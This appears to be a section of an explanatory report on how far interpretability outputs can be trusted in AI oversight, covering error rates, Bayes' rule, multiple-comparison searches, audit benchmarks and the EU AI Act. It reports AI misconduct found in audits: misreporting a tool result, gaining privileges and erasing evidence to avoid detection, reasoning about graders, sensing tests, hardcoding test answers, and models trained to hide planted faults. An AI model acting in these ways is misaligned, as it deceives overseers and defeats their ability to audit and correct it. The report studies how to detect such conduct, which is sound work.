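The 49–55% and 76–93% rates are calculated over everything the tool produced. The 58% and 30% rates are the shares of bad outputs that looked good. Only the bottom three rows cover outputs that had already passed some selection or convinced somebody, which is the overseer's situation. Even in those rows, an inserted word that slightly activates a feature does not prove that the feature's label is wrong.

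Comparisons within a row are fairly safe because Lek and colleagues used the same judge for all four autoencoders, and Palod and colleagues gave every group the same kind of problems. Comparisons between rows are mostly meaningless. For example, the higher rate for claims than for features doesn't show that labels are more reliable than written descriptions, since one description contains many claims. The table omits Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and random networks because it produced overlapping score curves rather than an error rate.

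Some percentages look like error rates but have a different denominator. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) traces 43.5% of the errors it analysed to poor automatic feature labels. Because the analysis covered only cases that had already gone wrong, this doesn't mean 43.5% of all labels are poor.

### From a pass rate to the chance of error

Suppose 90% of the labels from random networks look convincing. This figure measures only how often bad labels look convincing, so it doesn't follow that a convincing label from a trained network is 90% likely to be wrong. If every label from the trained network were right, the chance of error would be zero, but the figure would still be 90%.

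Let π be the share of all outputs that are right, s the share of right outputs that look convincing, and f the share of wrong outputs that look convincing. Right and convincing outputs then make up sπ of the total, and wrong and convincing ones make up f(1 − π). Dividing the wrong ones by all the convincing ones gives Bayes' rule:

chance that a convincing output is wrong = f(1 − π) / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

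If s and f are equal, they cancel and the chance is 1 − π, however high the pass rate is. So when null outputs look as good as real ones, an overseer learns nothing from seeing that an output looks good.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 feature labels, 30% are right, and 90% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones look convincing. The convincing labels then include 270 right ones and 420 wrong ones, so 61% of them (420/690) are wrong. An overseer who picked a label at random would be wrong 70% of the time, so choosing a convincing one helps only a little.

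Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation. Their score-based rule passed 84% of the well-explained features and 58% of the incoherent ones. The experts estimated that these two groups were about equally common, so about 41% of the features that pass would be incoherent (58/142), compared with 50% before the check. Individual experts passed 55 to 75% of the well-explained features and at most 13 to 33% of the incoherent ones, though a classifier extended their verdicts to most features. At the middle of each range, about a quarter of the features that pass would be incoherent. The reference set contains many hard cases, so both methods may do better on typical features.

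The share of wrong outputs also matters when applying a rate from one setting to another. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half the answers wrong, because false trust is rare when an AI is nearly always right. With a one-sided argument, false trust was 44%. If the AI had been wrong only 10% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would have been 8%.

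### When a second check helps

Suppose the overseer in the invented example applies a second check that 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong labels pass. If the two checks are independent, 216 of the 270 right labels and 84 of the 420 wrong ones remain. The chance that a remaining label is wrong is 84/300, or 28%.

Independence here means that a wrong label that passed the first check is no more likely than any other wrong label to pass the second. An example from Huang and colleagues shows how badly this assumption can fail. A neuron is active only on "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". The usual test for such labels used ten passages, five on which the neuron was most active and five random ones. The label can lose points only if "2001" appears in a random passage. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The wrong label therefore gets a perfect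 score about 99.5% of the time, and it would almost certainly get another if the overseer repeated the test with new random passages.

The second check's pass rate among the wrong labels that survived the first one is therefore what counts:

| Surviving wrong labels that pass the second check | Right labels left | Wrong labels left | Chance that a remaining label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 216 | 84 | 28% |
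| 50% | 216 | 210 | 49% |
| 80% | 216 | 336 | 61% |

In the last row, the second check passes right and wrong labels equally often, so it discards a fifth of each and leaves the share of wrong labels unchanged.

Established measures of autoencoder quality may overlap in this way. The partly random autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained with restricted directions came close to a fully trained one on three measures besides label scores. It scored 0.79 against 0.85 for rebuilding activations, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts using features. To the extent that its features are meaningless, passing all four measures is much weaker evidence than four independent passes would be.

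Two checks are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two language models from different developers, which write labels and test each other's. The test also includes passages that activate a feature with a similar direction but not the labelled feature itself. Such passages are much more likely than random ones to expose a label that is slightly too broad, like "2000 and 2001". Changing the feature and watching the behaviour of the model that contains it would add another kind of evidence. An organisation can measure the remaining overlap between two checks by running both on the same set of wrong outputs and counting how many pass both.

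### Searching many features for a match

Overseers seldom pick an output at random. Someone who suspects that the hospital's model treats men and women differently might search an autoencoder's features for one that is more active on messages from men. Suppose each irrelevant feature has a probability p of showing a striking difference by chance. If features behave independently, the chance of at least one false match among n features is

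1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 16,384 independent features and a p of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one false match is 81%. The expected number of false matches is np, or about 1.6, even if the features are not independent. If exactly one feature tracks the sender's sex and the search finds it 90% of the time, about 65% of the matches across many such searches would be false (1.6 false for every 0.9 true); if no feature does, every match would be false.

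*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a search of 24,576 GPT-2 features for any whose activity correlated with whether a text was correct. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about 1,200 matches, so the search corrected for the number of features. This lowered the threshold to about 0.000002, and 307 features passed. The features most associated with incorrect text included some for hedging and uncertainty, which would look persuasive in a report. Yet the strongest correlation was only 0.238, so no single feature accounted for more than 6% of the variation in correctness.

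Correcting for the number of features removes chance matches but leaves real ones that are misleading. Ma and colleagues picked each set of 100 supposed reasoning features from at least 16,384. The selected features had an average gap between reasoning and ordinary text of 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations, depending on the model, layer and data. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the largest gap that chance would normally produce is only about 0.2. These features would have passed any reasonable correction, yet inserting a few words still activated many of them.

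Another problem with searching the labels instead of the activity is that many features can share one label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 hand-labelled features and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label left as much uncertainty about which feature it was as a choice among seven equally likely ones. An overseer who finds a label that fits a suspicion should therefore count the other features with that label before treating the feature they found as special.

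The overseer can also measure how good a match the search would find by chance. In the hospital example, the overseer would randomly reassign which messages came from men, repeat the whole search, and record the best match each time. A match worth pursuing should beat nearly all of these, and it should appear again in messages that the overseer set aside before the search. The record should state how many features the search covered, because a reader who sees only the best-matching feature cannot tell how surprising its match is.

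### Measuring an organisation's own rates

Bayes' rule needs s, f and π. An organisation can estimate f as the share of outputs known to be wrong that look convincing, using outputs from random-weight copies of the model or errors it has planted. It can estimate s the same way from outputs known to be right, which are harder to find. One source, suggested by Huang and colleagues' example, is labels about spelling or exact words, which a program can check. Another is small models trained on artificial data with known facts.

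The remaining quantity, π, follows from the share c of ordinary outputs that look convincing:

c = sπ + f(1 − π)

π = (c − f) / (s − f)

In the invented example, c is 0.69, so π is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for language models that grade other models' answers.

Small samples make every one of these shares uncertain. If k of n cases look convincing, an approximate 95% interval for the true share is

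[k + 1.92 ± 1.96 √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)] / (n + 3.84)

If 30 of 50 planted errors look convincing, the interval for f runs from 46% to 72%. If none of 20 planted errors looks convincing, f could still be as high as 16%.

The estimate of π is much less certain than s or f, because the formula divides by the gap between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with 1/(s − f)². With 50 right cases, 50 wrong ones and 1,000 ordinary outputs, the 95% margin of error on the invented 30% is about 34 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 64%. With the same numbers of cases, a check that passes 80% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones would give a margin of about 15 points. It therefore helps to find a check that separates known right cases from known wrong ones well before using it to estimate π.

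*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the method with a good check, a classifier that judged whether items from two reviewers were similar. The classifier was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval, the researchers redrew the reviewed papers and both accuracy figures at random 10,000 times, recalculated the result each time, and kept the middle 95% of the results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a way to narrow the interval by choosing the mix of test cases.

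A more serious risk is that planted errors differ from real ones. When Huang and colleagues paired labels with randomly chosen neurons, the labels scored 0.00 on a measure where the original pairings averaged 0.56. An organisation that planted only swapped labels might find that none of them looked convincing and conclude that every convincing label is right. Real errors are often near misses, like "belt" for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt". Outputs from random networks are also a special kind of error. It is better to plant several kinds of error, calculate the result separately for each, and report the range. If c is lower than f, the formula gives a negative share, which means either the sample is too small or the planted errors are more convincing than the real ones.

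The organisation can also estimate the rate more directly by drawing a random sample of the outputs that its readers found convincing in ordinary work, examining each one as thoroughly as it can, and counting the wrong ones. If 24 of 40 are wrong, the interval is 45% to 74%. This method doesn't require planted cases or Bayes' rule, but establishing the truth takes time. Kim and colleagues spent about eight hours building their reference set, or two minutes per feature, and still describe it as one author's interpretation. Interventions would take longer. But the organisation would learn more about its convincing outputs from 40 careful examinations than from the 100 known cases in the invented example.

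## Deciding how much weight the evidence can bear in oversight

An organisation that examines 40 of its convincing outputs might find that half of them are wrong. Whether this endangers anyone depends on what the organisation does with such outputs. The argument for a serious risk has four premises:

1. An interpretability output can be convincing and wrong.
2. Overseers often can't tell.
3. Decisions about AI systems rest on such outputs.
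4. No other check catches the error in time.

Plenty of evidence shows that interpretability outputs can be convincing and wrong. The evidence that overseers can't tell when an output is wrong is narrower, since it comes mostly from students and lay people looking at heat maps. Whether decisions are based on the outputs, and whether anything else would catch an error, depends on how developers work. Most public detail about this comes from Anthropic.

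### How developers use the outputs before a release

In the published cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, written descriptions mostly supplied ideas that researchers then tested in other ways. In one case, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions suggested the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 contributed more than one for numbers ending in 92, which is consistent with that explanation.

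The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. This may well be right, but the graph supports only the account of the arithmetic. The auditors still depended on their reading of the descriptions for the more alarming question of motive.

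The same division appears in later audits. Bazzani and Mossing report that written descriptions are now common in audits before release. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. According to the descriptions, it did the clean-up to avoid detection. If they were wrong, they could have misled auditors about the model's motive but would not have hidden its actions. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. If the descriptions had been wrong in those cases, the prompt and output would not have exposed the error.

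Developers publish their test results in system cards. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) rates alignment risk, roughly the risk that the model's own aims or conduct cause harm, as "very low". Anthropic cites interpretability analyses alongside tests of behaviour in the card's summary of the alignment assessment, so interpretability outputs are part of the published case for release. But Anthropic also says it tries to corroborate findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. No one approved or stopped a release based on an interpretability output alone in the published cases from the Opus 4.6 audit.

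The outputs may have more influence indirectly, when overseers use them to judge whether a model knows it is being tested. If it does, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence about how it will behave in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any description suggested a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations.

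Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect the belief. They steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test and rewrote prompts to be more realistic. The measured rate moved in the expected direction or stayed the same. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but the researchers warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

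In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the measure detected suspicion of being tested less often than the model openly stated it. The 50 tokens examined often did not include the short passage in which the model mentioned its suspicion, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not express it. A low rate elsewhere could therefore lead an overseer to trust good behaviour when the model had recognised the test. The behaviour test couldn't correct this error, because interpreting its result would depend on the same faulty measurement.

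The argument for a serious risk therefore seems weak when auditors can rerun a prompt, read a record of actions or search the training data. It is much stronger for a model's unspoken beliefs and motives. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) observes that system cards use interpretability tools on these questions, which have no known answer, and mostly hedge about how far to trust the results.

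### Whether auditors do better with the tools

If the tools made auditors much more accurate, occasional errors might be acceptable. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving different sets of tools to language models acting as auditors.

The most favourable result comes from an auditing game, in which researchers plant a fault in a model and an auditor has to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to exploit many of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the documents, reward models give such recipes higher scores. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the reason for such habits.

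Without access to the training data, auditors found the motive 12 to 15% of the time with written descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them. Sparse autoencoders did not help. The descriptions also helped auditors who could search all the training data, but not those who could search only the part containing the invented documents, where a simple search worked well.

This is a real improvement, but it depended on some favourable choices. The researchers read a layer where earlier work had found signs of the motive. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned particular habits but not the reward-model biases behind them. They had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which earlier rules had undervalued. That change seems fair, though it favours a tool that produces such evidence.

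*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison using 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and all were then trained not to confess to it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

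| Tools available to the auditor | Planted behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and the model continues raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and the auditor dictates the start of the reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. They did better than chat only when another language model generated many varied prompts for them.

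Results for the five tools that read or alter activations depended on the models' training. When models had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. With more effective training against confessing, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. So the tools helped most where the fault was easiest to find, which is discouraging for anyone worried about a model that conceals its faults well.

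The tools clearly helped with some models, though the averages don't show it. In one model with planted scepticism about AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. In another model, which faked solutions by hardcoding the answers to tests, the autoencoder found features for programming problems and their input formats. The auditor did not turn this evidence into a hypothesis about what the model was doing wrong, so it asked only general questions about coding and missed the fault.

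Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could distract the auditor. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor pursued those instead. Auditors that read summaries of another system's tests questioned the model about a third as often as auditors that had only chat. In the experiment by Kaur et al., practitioners also spent less time on the task when they had interpretability tools.

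Planted faults may differ from faults that arise on their own, so Karvonen and colleagues built a test from natural behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd responses and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In 26 of 30 responses, for example, the model Gemma-3-27B wrongly described the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. An auditor, Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It always saw the original conversation, and in some conditions could also use an interpretability tool up to five times.

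None of the tools improved the auditor's predictions overall. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, the auditor's AUROC changed by −0.005 with an activation oracle, −0.012 with written descriptions and −0.005 with a sparse autoencoder, all compatible with no effect. The result was similar with auditors from two other companies, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising how the auditor used the tools. Some outputs improved the auditor's answers, but others gave no useful information or misled the auditor. When an edit changed the behaviour, the written descriptions almost always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

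This negative result deserves weight because several of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles or written descriptions. A weak auditor is also unlikely to explain it, though that might explain the AuditBench results. But the test excluded interventions, which would have nearly revealed the answer, and it covered only behaviour that a change in the prompt can explain.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason why planted faults are easier to detect. A planted fault often puts an unexpected concept into the activations, such as a secret word that never appeared in the conversation. When a natural behaviour comes from something in the prompt, the activations contain the concepts one would expect from that prompt. If this is right, the tools are better at showing that something unexpected is present than at showing which of several expected things caused an answer.

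### How much reliance researchers recommend

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is sceptical of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model through its individual parts. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that an explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, but the weights of a large model fill terabytes. Shortening the account that much loses the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The essay also cites the field's poor record. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months analysing one task in a large model, but the parts they identified explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.

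The argument about rare cases is strong against anyone who wants a complete guarantee, but weaker against an overseer with a narrow question, such as whether the hospital's model relies on "Sent from mobile". Hendrycks prefers to study and alter patterns of activity across many units at once, but those methods need the same checks. In AuditBench, steering towards honesty, which is one such method, did worse than chat alone, although another kind of steering was among the better tools that use activations.

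Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once thought that interpretability might reliably detect deception in advanced AI, but no longer does. Current tools miss things, so researchers can't use them to show that a model contains no deception. Nanda is more optimistic about using them to show that a model is misaligned. But behavioural tests also have deep flaws, since a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. On this view, developers should combine several imperfect checks, for instance by using a probe that needs few resources to flag conversations for a slower review that needs more. Interpretability is useful in such a combination if it sometimes catches what the other checks miss, even if it is no more accurate than they are.

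This seems the most reasonable position, but its value depends on the checks failing in different ways. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) proposes judging methods by measurable tasks connected to safety goals. For example, in earlier work on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, simple steering worked better than complex methods. CHIVE is a test of this general kind, and the tools tested with it did not pass.

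Others reply that behaviour tests alone are clearly inadequate. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, cites an update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering to users, a problem that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not revealed. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the case doesn't show that an interpretability tool would have caught the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue more specifically that asking a model whether it had an unspoken suspicion of being tested relies on its honesty and may prompt it to draw new conclusions. A tool that describes an earlier activation may avoid both problems, though they concede that it could also infer things the activation does not contain.

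They mainly defend written descriptions as a source of hypotheses that other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors need the tool even for this. They told two older Claude models about four behaviours from the work on written descriptions, left out the causes, and asked for five guesses. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But the people who summarised the behaviours for the models knew the causes, which may have influenced the details they included. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one to pursue, whereas in the Russian-language case the repeated mentions of one language gave researchers a reason to look for a particular fault in the training data.

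### False reassurance and false alarm

An interpretability output can wrongly suggest to an overseer that a faulty model is sound, or that a sound model is faulty. A false alarm takes up staff time, may delay a useful system, and can lead developers to retrain a model for a fault it doesn't have. But it usually leads to an investigation, which may reveal the mistake. False reassurance tends to end the investigation, so the mistake may stay hidden until the model does harm.

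None of the three tests measured false alarms about sound models. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and an auditor could succeed with one right guess and nine wrong ones. The auditing game used a model known to be misaligned, and CHIVE covered the causes of behaviour, not whether a model was safe. An organisation that wants to know its false alarm rate would have to include sound models in the test and let auditors report that they found nothing.

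Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and auditors wrongly report a fault in 5% of the sound ones. These figures are invented, but two of the detection rates below are real. 15% is the upper figure for auditors in the auditing game who had written descriptions but no access to the training data, and 58% is the best overall result in AuditBench.

| Share of faulty models detected | Chance that a reported fault is real | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
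|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | 9.0% |
| 58% | 56% | 4.7% |
| 95% | 68% | 0.6% |

In the first row, auditors report faults in 15 of the 100 faulty models and 45 of the 900 sound ones, so a quarter of the reports are right. That is well above the initial 10% chance of a fault, so a reported model is probably worth a closer look. The clean results cover 85 faulty models and 855 sound ones, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 9%. A tool that misses most faults can still produce useful leads, but its clean results provide almost no evidence that a model is sound.

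How low the chance has to be before release depends on the costs. If p is the chance of a fault, F the cost of releasing a faulty model and H the cost of holding back a sound one, holding back is the better choice when pF is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

p > H / (H + F)

If releasing a faulty model is 19 times as bad as holding back a sound one, the highest acceptable chance that a released model is faulty is 1/20, or 5%. A clean result from the 58% method brings the chance just below that limit, but a clean result from the 15% method leaves it far above. Even the 58% figure is optimistic for a model that hides its faults well. On the hardest group in AuditBench, auditors succeeded only 22.2% of the time on average across the tools.

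A false alarm can also cause false reassurance by drawing effort away from the real fault, as happened in AuditBench when auditors pursued the invented confessions. An organisation should therefore limit the time it spends on a lead from an interpretability tool, and run its ordinary tests whatever the tool shows.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

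The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account when interpreting the output, but it doesn't require any particular tool or set a standard for how faithful one must be. It warns about automation bias toward the AI system's output, but an overseer has as much reason to be careful with the tool that explains that output. Several of the experiments on false trust suggest that a provider could make over-reliance worse by attaching a plausible heat map to every answer. A blind test of readers would give better evidence of whether the display helps people interpret the system correctly.

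These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The hospital's model would probably count as high-risk, because the list includes emergency patient triage. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose language models, so Article 14 does not govern a developer's audit of such a model before release.

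### A rule of use

Almost any output is enough to start an inquiry, because an inquiry does little harm compared with a serious fault that nobody looks into. To support a finding, an output should pass the checks for that type of output and agree with evidence that doesn't come from the same tool. An organisation should rely on a clean result only to the extent that it has measured how often the tool detects the kind of fault in question.

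| Output | May start an inquiry if | May support a finding if | What a clean result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | It highlights something that should not matter | Changing that part affects the answers more than changing other parts | Nothing unexpected stood out on the inputs tested |
| Probe score | It exceeds a threshold set in advance | The probe passes tests with matched confounds, and records of what the model did agree | Faults like those in the probe's tests are less likely, in line with its detection rate |
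| Feature label | A feature with a worrying label is active | The label survives a search for counterexamples, and changing the feature changes the behaviour | Very little, because the autoencoder may have no feature for the fault |
| Written description | A worrying theme recurs and is absent from comparison cases | Training data, changed prompts or an intervention confirm it | Very little, because the text covers few activations and leaves things out |

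A claim about an unspoken motive will often reach only the second column. The overseer can then report it as an unresolved concern and, if the possible harm is large, ask for more tests or a delay without treating the claim as established.

Before approving a release, the overseer can set aside every reassuring interpretability output whose detection rate nobody has measured, and check whether the remaining evidence is sufficient. In the hospital example, this excludes the map that highlights "chest pain". That leaves last month's messages, which the model sorts incorrectly once someone deletes "Sent from mobile".
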